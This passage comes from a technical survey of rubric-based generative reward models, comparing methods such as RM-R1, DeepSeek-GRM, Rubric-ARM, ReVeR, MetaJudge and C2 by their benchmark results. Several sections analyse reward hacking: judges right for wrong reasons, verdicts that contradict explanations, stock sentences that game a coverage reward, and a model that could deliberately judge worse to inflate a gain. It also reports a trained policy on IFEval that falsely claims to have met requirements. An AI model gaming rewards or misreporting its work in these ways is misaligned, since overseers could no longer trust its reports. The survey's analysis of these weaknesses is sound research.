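| Original model, prompted only | 85.8% |
| With reinforcement learning | 89.5% |
| With reinforcement learning and rubrics | 90.1% |
| With task classification as well | 90.8% |
| With distillation as well (RM-R1) | 91.4% |

Rubrics account for 0.6 points of the total gain of 5.6, and reinforcement learning alone for 3.7. RewardBench may understate what rubrics can do. The same base model, fine-tuned to output only a verdict with no reasoning, scored 90.9% on RewardBench, half a point below RM-R1. On RMB, another preference benchmark, it scored 65.9% and RM-R1 scored 73.0%. Writing out the assessment therefore helped much more on RMB, but the test that isolates the rubric's effect covers only RewardBench.

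Chen and colleagues illustrate the quality of the rubrics with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and picked the response that the label favoured. A version trained without distillation wrote about relevance and organisation and picked the other response. But one of RM-R1's reasons was that vision loss is not typical of the disease, although the disease can cause it by damaging the retina. During training, this verdict would still earn the full reward because it matches the label.

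### Several rubrics for one judgment: DeepSeek-GRM

RM-R1 can only compare two responses. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, which can score any number of responses, including one. The model reads the prompt and the responses, writes criteria called principles, uses them to write a critique, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10.

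Before training the model, the team checked whether principles help. On RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons, the untrained Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles and 64.0% with its own. It scored 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o and filtered to keep only those that led GPT-4o to the correct verdict. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles (76.1% without, 75.9% with) but reached 77.8% with the filtered ones. The filter used the labels of the test pairs, so the filtered results indicate how much good principles could help, not what a model can achieve without knowing the answer.

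The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, starts by sampling principles and critiques from existing models. The team discarded samples with wrong scores and prompts that were too easy. For some prompts, they also told the model which response was best. The critiques in these hinted samples sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Leaving out the hinted samples lowered the fine-tuned model's average over four benchmarks by 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 points for the unhinted samples.

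In the GRPO stage that followed, the model received a reward of 1 if it gave the best response the highest score, with no tie for first place, and −1 otherwise. When there was only one response, its score had to match the label exactly. The finished model averaged 69.9, compared with 68.8 before reinforcement learning and 67.5 without the principles, so in this system writing principles contributed more than the reinforcement learning stage.

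DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same responses several times, with different principles each time, and add up the scores:

total score of a response = score from sample 1 + … + score from sample k

Suppose three samples give response A scores of 8, 6 and 7, and response B scores of 6, 7 and 5. A wins 21 to 18, even though the second sample scored B higher. That sample's rubric may have emphasized plain language, while the other two emphasized safety. Adding up scores also makes ties less likely, because totals can take more values than a single score from 1 to 10.

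The benchmark average rose from 67.9 with one random sample to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. A more conventional generative judge that the team trained from the same base model on compatible data gained only 0.6 points from eight samples. The team also trained a scalar "meta" reward model, from the same 27-billion-parameter base as the judge, to predict which samples were correct. Using only the half it rated highest raised the 32-sample result to 72.8. On RewardBench, 32 unfiltered samples did about as well as a 671-billion-parameter model, but each judgment then requires 32 written assessments.

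A scalar reward model trained on compatible data with the Bradley–Terry loss averaged 68.6, close to the single-judgment result of 69.9. The scalar model scored much higher on tasks with verifiable answers (66.7% to 59.8%) and much lower on RMB (57.9% to 69.0%). Self-written principles appear to help most when there is no single correct answer.

### Learning to write rubrics from preference pairs

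A separate generator needs example rubrics. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues produced them with a method called Contrastive Rubric Generation. They gave a language model a prompt and two responses, labeled as preferred and rejected, and had it write criteria that explained the preference. Some criteria are hard rules, which state the prompt's explicit requirements, and others are principles, which describe more general qualities.

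In one prompt, for example, the task is to give the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". Both satisfy the hard rule, which requires a negative sentence. They differ on the principles, which require the rewrite to keep the original's intent and main components.

To remove poor rubrics, the team had the same model judge each pair again using its rubric, and kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the label. The resulting collection covers about 35,700 prompts. The team then fine-tuned two models on it, a generator and a judge, which together form Rubric-RM. The generator writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the judge gives a verdict based on the prompt, both responses and the rubric. Because the rubric depends only on the prompt, developers can store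 it and reuse it for every response to that prompt.

For scientific and medical prompts, the team generated its own responses and ranked them with two existing scalar reward models instead of using labels from people or strong judges. Any bias in those models, such as a preference for length, can therefore end up in the rubrics as a criterion that seems reasonable.

The 8-billion-parameter Rubric-RM averaged 70.1 over ten benchmark scores, 8.4 points more than the best 7-billion-parameter competitor. The same base model scored 57.7 when only prompted to write a rubric and judge by it. Since both the generator and the judge had extra training, neither comparison shows how much the rubrics contributed.

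A test with commercial models better isolates the effect of the rubrics because the judge stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9 on its own and 71.3 with rubrics from GPT-4.1 mini. Nearly half of the gain came from one test of precise instruction following, where the score rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. The rubrics lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6% on RewardBench's easier chat comparisons, and from 73.5% to 69.9% on medical comparisons from HealthBench. A generated rubric helps a judge check explicit constraints, but it can also lead the judge to give too little weight to qualities it would have assessed well without the rubric.

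CDRRM takes a similar, contrast-driven approach. It compares the preferred and rejected responses, then turns the differences into a rubric.

### Training the generator and judge in turn: Rubric-ARM

Rubric-RM's generator never finds out whether its rubrics help the judge, because the two models learn separately by imitation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, connected them in a system called Rubric-ARM. They treat the rubric as a latent action. It is an action because the generator chooses it, and latent because the data contains no correct rubric to compare it with. Only its effect on the verdict reveals its value. The aim is to maximise

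E[1 if the judge's verdict matches the label, otherwise 0]

where E averages over preference pairs, the rubrics that the generator writes for them and the verdicts that the judge gives.

Training the generator and the judge at the same time would be unstable. If the judge changes, a rubric that used to earn a reward may no longer earn one, so the generator has no steady target. The judge has the same problem when the rubrics keep changing. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the models in turn, after supervised fine-tuning on synthetic rubrics and judgments.

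The judge is trained first. The generator writes one rubric for each preference pair, and the judge trains on these stored rubrics. It receives one reward for the correct verdict and another for a properly formatted assessment that covers every criterion. Then the judge stays fixed while the generator tries different rubrics, receiving a reward of 1 when the judge reaches the correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The cycle repeats on a new part of the data.

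A variance argument supports this order. Reinforcement learning estimates from random samples how to change a model's parameters. If the estimates vary a lot from sample to sample, training follows chance more than the true direction of improvement. Let p be the probability that the judge is correct with a given rubric, and let u be the gradient of the log-probability of a model's output, which gives the direction in which training would push the parameters to make that output more likely. For a fixed rubric, the variance of the judge's estimate is

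p(1 − p)‖u(judge)‖²

while the variance of the generator's estimate has two parts:

E[p(1 − p)‖u(generator)‖²] + Var(p · u(generator))

The p(1 − p) in both formulas reflects uncertainty about whether the verdict will be correct. The generator has an extra term because different rubrics push its parameters in different directions and lead to correct verdicts at different rates. Suppose p is 0.8, both gradients have length 1, and the extra term is half its upper limit, p² = 0.64. The judge's variance is then 0.16 and the generator's is 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48, three times as much. It makes sense to make the judge competent before the generator starts learning from such a noisy signal.

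The argument proves less than the paper's theorem suggests. To show that the generator's variance is always larger, Xu and colleagues assume that its gradient is long enough relative to the judge's. For a fixed p, this assumption is the conclusion rearranged. They defend it by pointing out that rubrics and judgments are of similar length and use the same vocabulary, which is reasonable but not a measurement. The theorem also compares the two phases of training with each other, not alternating training with simultaneous training.

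Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on the ten scores used for Rubric-RM, which had reached 70.1. Reversing the training order, so that the generator was trained before the judge, lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4, and dropping the format reward lowered it to 72.6. In both cases, roughly 70% of the loss came from the same test of precise instruction following, where the score fell from 41.9% to about 25%. The order made little difference on most of the other tests, and the reversed order did better on easier chat comparisons.

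Short rubrics and judgments also make the system fast. It took 33.5 seconds for 100 prompts, compared with 260 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

### Criteria written to fit a verdict

RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM read the responses before they write a rubric. Either could already favor one response, perhaps the longer one, and write a criterion such as "gives comprehensive information" to support that preference. The written assessment would look principled, and a correct verdict would earn the reward either way. The same weakness is built into RM-R1's distillation data, because the teacher model was given the answer and had to justify it.

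Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM avoid this when judging, because their generators see only the prompt. But Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that such generators can still inherit the bias from rubrics written by a teacher that saw both responses. Both worked on OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM, so they are criticising their own earlier method.

Their main concern is that a contrast can leave out relevant criteria. In the ibuprofen example, both responses refer the patient to a doctor or pharmacist, so the referral doesn't help explain why A won. If neither had mentioned bleeding, a contrast between them would give no reason to include the bleeding warning either. The filter used in OpenRubrics would not detect the omission, because a rubric can reproduce the label without the missing criterion. Another problem is that the student model has to reproduce criteria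 that the teacher derived from responses the student never sees.

Whether this matters depends on the rubric's purpose. A judge choosing between two existing responses needs only the criteria on which they differ. But a policy in training writes new responses, and some may fail a requirement that both original responses met.

### ReVeR: criteria from the task alone

Liu and Wang designed ReVeR, published in October 2026, to answer this objection. Its generator reads only the prompt. Before writing any criteria, it works out what the user wants, which requirements are binding, what a competent reader would expect, and how a response could fail while still looking relevant. It is instructed to keep a criterion only if good responses that differ in substance could all satisfy it. Like Rubric-RM, ReVeR separates hard rules from principles.

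The judge scores each response separately and can run short Python programs. It uses them for mechanical requirements, such as a word limit, and relies on its own reasoning for qualities such as relevance. It marks each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle from 0 to 100. The total is

S = (sum of hard-rule marks) + (sum of principle marks) / (101 × number of principles)

The second part is always below 1, so the principles can only decide between responses that satisfy the same number of hard rules. Suppose the bleeding warning and the referral are hard rules, while naming an alternative and using plain language are principles. If response A satisfies both hard rules and gets 10 and 40 on the principles, its total is 2 + 50/202 = 2.25. If response B satisfies only one hard rule but gets 95 and 90 on the principles, its total is 1 + 185/202 = 1.92, so A still ranks higher. This protection depends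 on the generator classifying the criteria correctly. ReVeR reserves hard rules for explicit requirements, and a patient who asks whether ibuprofen is safe has not explicitly asked about bleeding, so the generator could classify the bleeding warning as a principle.

Liu and Wang call their training method label-blind distillation. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote a rubric from the prompt and judged the two responses in separate sessions, without knowing which one people preferred. The team then checked the label and kept the teacher's outputs only if the preferred response had scored higher. Of 41,388 preference pairs, 30,310 (73.2%) passed. In about three-quarters of the rejected pairs, the teacher had ranked the less preferred response higher. The labels therefore affect which rubrics the student learns from, but not how those rubrics are worded.

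The generator and judge both started from Qwen3.5-4B. After distillation, Liu and Wang trained a second version of the generator with GRPO, keeping the judge fixed. In this stage, each rubric was rewarded directly using the preference label, earning 1 if the judge scored the preferred response higher and 0 if it scored the two equally or the other response higher.

ReVeR's average preference accuracy over 11 benchmark scores rose from 57.0% for the untrained model to 68.1% after distillation and 69.1% after reinforcement learning. The teacher scored 71.7%, Rubric-ARM 66.3%, and the best 32-billion-parameter reasoning model 65.8%. Averaging five judgments per response raised ReVeR's two trained versions to 73.5% and 73.8%.

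The reinforcement-trained ReVeR's lead over Rubric-ARM comes entirely from instruction following. ReVeR averages 69.1% on the four scores that measure it, compared with 57.3% for Rubric-ARM. On the other seven scores, ReVeR averages 69.2% and Rubric-ARM 71.5%. Programs can check more in instruction following than in the other areas, so ReVeR's tools may explain much of its advantage. The comparison does not separate the effect of the tools from that of the task-derived rubrics.

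Two of the paper's examples show these effects. One prompt requires the letter p at least 15 times. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM wrote the same rule, but ReVeR's judge ran a program that counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other, while Rubric-ARM's judge repeatedly chose the response with 13. In the other example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years and gives no interest rate. Rubric-ARM's rubric required the response to multiply an annual amount, which the user had not given, by the number of years. ReVeR's rubric required the response to ask for the missing information or state its assumptions.

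### Rubric fidelity

Liu and Wang also measured rubric fidelity, or how closely generated rubrics agree with expert-written ones, because preference accuracy cannot show whether a generator writes good criteria. They used RubricBench, where experts wrote each prompt's rubric from the instruction alone. Each system generated three rubrics for each of 419 chat prompts and 123 instruction-following prompts. The benchmark's matcher then checked whether each generated criterion meant the same as an expert's. The F1 score combines the share of generated criteria that have a match with the share of expert criteria that have one.

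| System | Preference accuracy (11 scores) | Rubric F1, chat | Rubric F1, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM, 8B | 63.9% | 22.8% | 32.2% |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | 66.3% | 23.6% | 34.9% |
| ReVeR, distilled | 68.1% | 32.1% | 46.3% |
| ReVeR, with reinforcement learning | 69.1% | 27.0% | 38.1% |

The distilled generator came closest to the experts, which supports writing criteria from the task. Reinforcement learning then raised preference accuracy by 1.0 point but lowered fidelity by 5.1 points on chat and 8.2 on instruction following. The accuracy gain is less certain than the fidelity loss, because Liu and Wang trained each version only once. On the RubricBench prompts, accuracy barely changed, from 52.7% to 52.3% on chat and from 61.0% to 62.1% on instruction following.

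The rubrics changed because the generator gets no reward for a tie, and two responses often satisfy the same hard rules. Principles rarely produce ties because they are scored out of 100. Hard rules made up nearly half of the distilled generator's chat criteria, but only 37.8% after reinforcement learning. On instruction following, their share dropped from about two-thirds to just over half. Ties fell to about 1% of pairs. The expert criteria that disappeared included plain requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. Generic qualities replaced them, and the share of chat criteria containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%.

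These principles were unreliable tie-breakers. On instruction-following pairs, the reinforcement-trained version was correct 77.1% of the time when hard rules decided the outcome and 46.5% of the time when principles did, slightly worse than guessing.

Fidelity is also an imperfect measure. For the prompt "how to drink water", the matcher accepted a criterion asking for "organized, coherent" advice that is "easy to follow" as equivalent to an expert's criterion asking for a clear step-by-step structure. But it rejected a criterion from the reinforcement-trained version that asked for advice "sufficiently clear and organized" to follow without specialised knowledge. Some of the measured drop may therefore reflect differences in wording, though the shift from hard rules to principles does not depend on the matcher. The expert rubrics also have flaws. The one for the letter-p prompt requires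 a continuous paragraph without lists, which the user never asked for.

A rubric that matches more of the expert criteria does not always lead to a more accurate verdict. On instruction following, the reinforcement-trained version was correct on 37.0% of pairs when its rubric matched none of the expert criteria and on 72.0% when it matched three. On chat, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many criteria matched.

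Liu and Wang also used the reward models to train policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 53.9 on four benchmarks. With direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of its own responses ranked by the reward model, the distilled ReVeR produced the best policy. That policy averaged 57.9, compared with 57.4 for the reinforcement-trained version, which is the more accurate reward model. With GRPO, the reinforcement-trained version produced the better policy of the two, averaging 57.4 compared with 56.6.

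Rubric-ARM, the most accurate of the pairwise rubric models tested, produced a policy that averaged only 51.8 under GRPO, below the original policy. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, the trained policy ended 56 of its 541 responses by explicitly claiming to have met the requirements, compared with one for the original policy. But the share of prompts on which it met every requirement fell from 72.1% to 63.4%.

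## Rubrics as an extra reward in training the reward model

A generative reward model that is rewarded only for picking the labelled response can be rewarded despite bad reasoning. If it guesses, it is right half the time, and GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guesses. Reward models that learn to write rubrics from preference labels have the same weakness. Developers can reduce it by adding a second reward term that checks the reasoning.

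In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred response B because response A omitted the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but it cited B's emoji, its clearly labelled options and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters. Its explanation included none of the expert's four reasons, while that of the larger o3 included three. Wang and colleagues call reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", though the term usually refers to a model hiding its goals during training.

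They also found that training on verdicts alone makes the reasoning worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The model still earned about as much reward for its verdicts as a model whose reasons were also checked during training.

### MetaJudge: matching human reasons

Wang and colleagues' method, MetaJudge, compares the reward model's reasons with those of human annotators. The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into reasons that each make one specific point, and removed vague or repeated ones. The remaining reasons serve as a rubric for the reward model's explanation.

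During training, the reward model lists its own reasons in order of importance before giving a verdict. Another language model matches them with the human reasons. Each reason can have only one match, so a single broad statement cannot earn credit for several human reasons. The reward is

reward = outcome × average precision

average precision = (sum of P(k) over every matched position k) / (number of human reasons)

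The outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that have a match. Suppose an annotator gave three reasons for the ibuprofen verdict, and the model lists four reasons, of which the first and third match. The average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.56. If the two matching reasons came third and fourth instead, the average precision would be (1/3 + 2/4) / 3 = 0.28. If the model wrongly picked response B, the reward would be zero regardless of its reasons.

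Wang and colleagues compared this reward with a reward for the verdict alone, keeping the rest of the training the same. The table shows preference accuracy on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise factually and logically correct responses.

| Base model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
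| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Part of the gain may come from a finer-grained reward. When every sampled verdict is correct, a verdict-only reward gives all samples the same score and so provides no training signal for GRPO, while average precision still gives them different scores. The comparison does not separate this effect from the benefit of the human reasons.

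The model's reasons also improved. Wang and colleagues measured rationale consistency, the share of human reasons that the model recovers. It was 25% before training, 21% after verdict-only training and 37% after training with the combined reward. On creative writing, which was outside the training domain and labelled by a different group of annotators, the figures were 24%, 17% and 25%, so the extra reward mostly prevented a decline there.

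A model could exploit this reward by listing many reasons. Average precision penalises wrong reasons placed before a match but not those after the last match, and training did not limit the list's length. But the evaluation fixed the number of reasons, so longer lists cannot explain the rise to 37%. It also used a different matching model from the one in training, so the reward model is less likely to have merely learned the first matcher's quirks.

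A model may also state the right reasons without using them, which is a harder problem. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted its explanations. Multiplying this reward by the outcome removes it for explanations with wrong verdicts, but does not show that the reasons produced the verdict. Researchers could test this by altering the reasons and seeing whether the verdict changes.

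MetaJudge also depends on expensive annotations. Wang and colleagues do not consider current models reliable substitutes for the annotators, because even the strongest of the 19 they evaluated recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

Two related methods also check the reward model's explanations. *R-Align* (2026) has a model identify the decisive factors in a human expert's explanation and check whether the reward model's explanation covers them. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a rubric generator writes one to five specific, checkable claims about the two responses, without saying which is better. A frozen verifier then compares the reward model's critique with these claims. *EnGRICH* removes the final choice from the critique before this comparison, so the verifier cannot give credit for the verdict.

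### Proxy-GRM: rubrics that work for another model

Proxy-GRM, from *Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), does not need human reasons. It judges pairs of responses to questions about images, writing a rubric, then an assessment, then a verdict. During training, a second model called the proxy receives the question, the image, both responses and the rubric, and makes its own choice. If the proxy picks the labelled response, the rubric earns a reward:

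reward = verdict + proxy + 0.5 × format

The verdict and proxy terms are each +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The format term is 1 or 0. A correctly formatted output with a right verdict and a useful rubric earns 2.5. If the verdict is right but the rubric leads the proxy to the wrong response, the reward is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. A wrong verdict with a useful rubric earns the same.

The choice of proxy strongly affects the reward model's accuracy. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples of following a given rubric. They then made a second version by training this model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding only its verdicts. The table shows the finished reward model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of 1,247 preference pairs involving images, and its average accuracy over three benchmarks.

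| Proxy used in training | VL-RewardBench | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 80.1% |
| Fine-tuned 7B | 75.2% | 81.3% |
| Fine-tuned 7B, then reinforcement learning | 73.4% | 80.0% |
| General-purpose 3B | 72.3% | 77.9% |
| General-purpose 7B | 73.7% | 79.8% |
| General-purpose 32B | 74.0% | 80.3% |

The best proxy added 3.0 points on VL-RewardBench, or about 38 more correct pairs. It added 0.3 points on one of the other two benchmarks and nothing on the other. Three of the five proxies lowered the average. The smallest lowered it most, and Qiu and colleagues say it could not tell good rubrics from bad ones early in training. They suggest that reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned proxy worse because a model rewarded only for verdicts becomes less faithful to the rubric it receives, which is the fault the proxy was supposed to correct in the reward model.

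Qiu and colleagues also gave the rubrics to three other models. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, rubrics from the reward model trained with the best proxy led to higher accuracy than those from the version trained without one, by an average of 1.8 points. The rest of the reward model's training, supervised fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, had a much larger effect. On VL-RewardBench, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 36.9% with its own rubrics, 52.3% with rubrics from the reward model trained without a proxy, and 54.1% with rubrics from the version trained with the proxy.

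A rubric can pass the proxy test without being a good standard. The proxy is given both responses, so it may pick the right one even if the rubric is useless. The "precise medical terms" rubric for the ibuprofen question passes this test, just as it would earn a reward based on the verdict alone. The reward model also writes the rubric after reading the responses, so it could describe the response it prefers and thereby reveal its verdict to the proxy. The transfer experiment cannot rule this out, because a hint about the winner would help other models too.

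*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses much the same test to filter rubrics. A verifier checks whether each rubric identifies the preferred output, and a model revises those that fail, up to five times. On the first attempt, 87% pass, and fewer than 4% are eventually discarded. The paper presents this as evidence that rubric generation is stable. A high pass rate could also mean that the test is easy, since a verifier that already recognises the better output will approve many uninformative rubrics.

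### DeltaRubric: rubrics that correct an error

One way to exclude uninformative rubrics is to compare the model's verdicts with and without the rubric. *DeltaRubric* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea for questions about images, where judges often rely on what sounds likely instead of checking the image. The same model acts as a planner, which writes a checklist for the two responses, and as a verifier, which works through the checks and gives a verdict. Training rewards the planner when its checklist corrects an error that the model made without one.

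In its simplest form, the comparison is a difference:

gain = (1 if the verdict with the checklist is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the verdict without it is right, otherwise 0)

Suppose the model picks response B for the ibuprofen question. A checklist that leads it to detect the missing bleeding warning and switch to A has a gain of 1. If the model had already picked A, the same checklist would have a gain of 0, and one that made it switch to B would have a gain of −1. A bland checklist that never changes the verdict always has a gain of 0.

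This closes one loophole in the proxy test but leaves another open, because "precise medical terms" can also make the model switch from B to A. The comparison also creates a new risk. If the model being trained also gives the verdict without a checklist, it could increase the gain by judging worse without one. Using a frozen copy of the original model for that verdict would avoid this.

Training raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench by 22.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 18.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains are measured against the base models before this training, so they include the effects of all of it, not just of rewarding corrections.

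### C2: recognising a misleading rubric

A rubric can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured this on 300 difficult pairs from RM-Bench, using two 8-billion-parameter judges trained by reinforcement learning. The judges' base models wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5 graded them from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as high quality and 1 or 2 as low.

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu 3 judge | Qwen3 judge |
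|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5's grades partly reflected how well a rubric separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so some link between the grades and accuracy is built in. Still, the judges did noticeably worse with a low-quality rubric than with none, so following a rubric faithfully can make a judge less accurate.

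C2 trains a generator to write helpful rubrics and a judge to recognise misleading ones, using only preference pairs. To create the training data, the untrained base model first judges a pair without a rubric. Its margin is

m = ln P(labelled response) − ln P(other response)

where P is the probability that the model gives to choosing each response. The margin is positive when the model favours the labelled response. The base model then writes 16 rubrics and judges the pair again with each one. A rubric is helpful if its margin is above both zero and the original margin, and misleading if its margin is below both. Kawabata and Sugawara keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. If either kind is missing, they sample again up to five times before discarding the pair.

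Suppose the base model initially gives response A, the labelled one, a probability of 0.40 and response B 0.60. The original margin is ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41. Three invented rubrics might change the probabilities as follows:

| Main criterion in the rubric | P(A) | P(B) | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of the bleeding risk | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 | Helpful |
| Contains correct information | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.08 | Neither |
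| Uses plain language | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1.39 | Misleading |

The middle rubric improves the margin, but the model still picks the wrong response, so the rubric does not count as helpful.

The generator learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization, with the helpful rubric as the preferred output and the misleading one as the rejected output. The judge learns with GRPO. Some of its training examples have no rubric. In the others, it receives one of the selected rubrics, has to call it helpful or misleading, and then picks a response. Its reward has three terms, each +1 or −1:

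reward = 0.6 × preference + 0.3 × rubric + 0.1 × format

The preference term checks the verdict, the rubric term checks whether the judge labelled the rubric correctly, and the format term checks the structure of the output. If the judge receives the misleading plain-language rubric and follows the format, there are four possible rewards:

| Judge's assessment of the rubric | Judge's verdict | Reward |
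|---|---|---|
| Misleading | A | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0 |
| Helpful | A | 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Misleading | B | −0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2 |
| Helpful | B | −0.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.8 |

The verdict has the larger weight. With equal weights, the two middle rows would earn the same reward. Kawabata and Sugawara chose the weights using 500 held-out examples.

After training, the generator writes a rubric for each new pair, and the judge classifies the rubric as helpful or misleading. If it is helpful, C2 uses the judge's verdict on the pair. Otherwise, C2 discards that verdict and runs the judge again without a rubric. C2 therefore generates about 2.3 to 2.4 times as much text as an ordinary reasoning judge.

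Compared with reasoning judges trained on the same preference pairs, C2 raised average accuracy on four preference benchmarks from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu 3 and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3. It still led by about two to three points on RewardBench when the ordinary judges used a similar amount of computation through majority voting. C2 matched the ordinary Qwen3 judge given rubrics from a model four times larger, but the ordinary Tulu 3 judge did far better than C2 when given such rubrics, reaching 70.4%.

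The table shows what happened when Kawabata and Sugawara removed parts of the system, with accuracy averaged over three of the benchmarks.

| Version | Tulu 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full C2 | 64.5% | 83.5% |
| Untrained rubric generator | 63.3% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary judge instead of C2's judge | 62.7% | 81.2% |
| No misleading rubrics in training | 60.9% | 80.7% |

Examples of bad rubrics mattered most. None of these versions removes only the rubric term from the reward, so that term's separate contribution is unknown.

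The judge could earn the rubric term without examining the rubric's merits. If it already prefers A, it can call every rubric that favours A helpful and every rubric that favours B misleading. Its assessment would then only repeat its verdict, and it would reject rubrics that could correct its mistakes. The labels have a similar flaw because they record a rubric's effect on the untrained model. "Precise medical terms" would count as helpful for the ibuprofen pair if it moved that model strongly enough towards A.

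Kawabata and Sugawara tested how C2 handles bad rubrics. As the share of low-quality rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3 judge's score fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. This shows that C2 resists bad rubrics, but not how it identifies them. When 90% of the rubrics were low-quality, C2 had few good ones to use, so much of its 70% score probably came from the judge's own ability. When most rubrics were good, the Tulu 3 version of C2 scored 51%, compared with 53% for the ordinary judge, possibly because C2 rejected some useful rubrics.

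Kawabata and Sugawara also inspected 80 rubrics from the Qwen3 generator and 80 from its base model, without knowing which model had written each. With training, the share with no errors rose from 35.0% to 52.5%, and the share that relied only on abstract questions such as "Is it accurate?" fell from 33.8% to 5.0%. But the share that added requirements beyond the prompt rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. Training a generator to separate two responses can encourage this, because an unnecessary requirement can still identify the preferred response.

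### OMNI-RRM: mentioning every criterion

*Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model that judges responses about images, video and audio. Its fixed rubric has five criteria: fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. Two teacher models, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored about 41,000 pairs of responses and justified their scores on each criterion. The reward model learned to reproduce these justifications through supervised fine-tuning and was then trained with GRPO.

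The GRPO reward is rule-based, with parts for format, preference and rationale. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the extra reward as one for referring to every criterion supplied. This is easy to check because it requires no human-written reasons or second judge. The reward can also stop a model from focusing on one obvious difference and ignoring the rest of the rubric.

But mentioning a criterion is much easier than applying it. For the ibuprofen question, a model could write "both responses are safe" and get credit for covering safety, even though response B omits the bleeding warning. It could satisfy the rule on every prompt by writing a stock sentence for each criterion. The preference part of the reward discourages wrong verdicts, but a model can still give the right verdict alongside stock sentences.

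Kong and colleagues report a gain of 17.7 percentage points in overall accuracy over the base model. That figure combines the effects of the teacher data, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it is not evidence that mentioning every criterion improves judgment.

### What each reward certifies

These tests treat the same judgment differently in the ibuprofen example. Suppose the reward model correctly picks A and writes one of three texts, which serves as both its rubric and its explanation. The table shows which tests each text would pass.

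| What the model writes | Human reasons (MetaJudge) | Useful to another model (Proxy-GRM) | Mentions all criteria (OMNI-RRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A warns of bleeding | Yes | Probably | No, covers only safety |
| A uses more precise medical terms | No | Probably | No |
| One stock sentence per criterion | No | Only if the proxy picks A anyway | Yes |

If the model would otherwise have picked B, DeltaRubric's test would give the same results as the proxy test for the first two rows. If the model would have picked A anyway, DeltaRubric's test would give no credit. On a single pair, only the comparison with human reasons can tell the bleeding warning from the medical terms. The usefulness tests can do so only over many pairs, and only if a preference for technical wording eventually leads to wrong verdicts.

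Rubrics that match human-written criteria slightly better also do not always make a judge more accurate. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) compares several ways of generating rubrics on RubricBench. One method matched fewer of the human-written criteria than a simpler baseline did, but its rubrics led to more accurate verdicts. Human-written rubrics still helped the judge far more than generated ones. It was correct on 47.0% of pairs without a rubric, 53.3% with the best generated rubrics and 75.1% with human-written ones. Human criteria are therefore still a good target for the reward.

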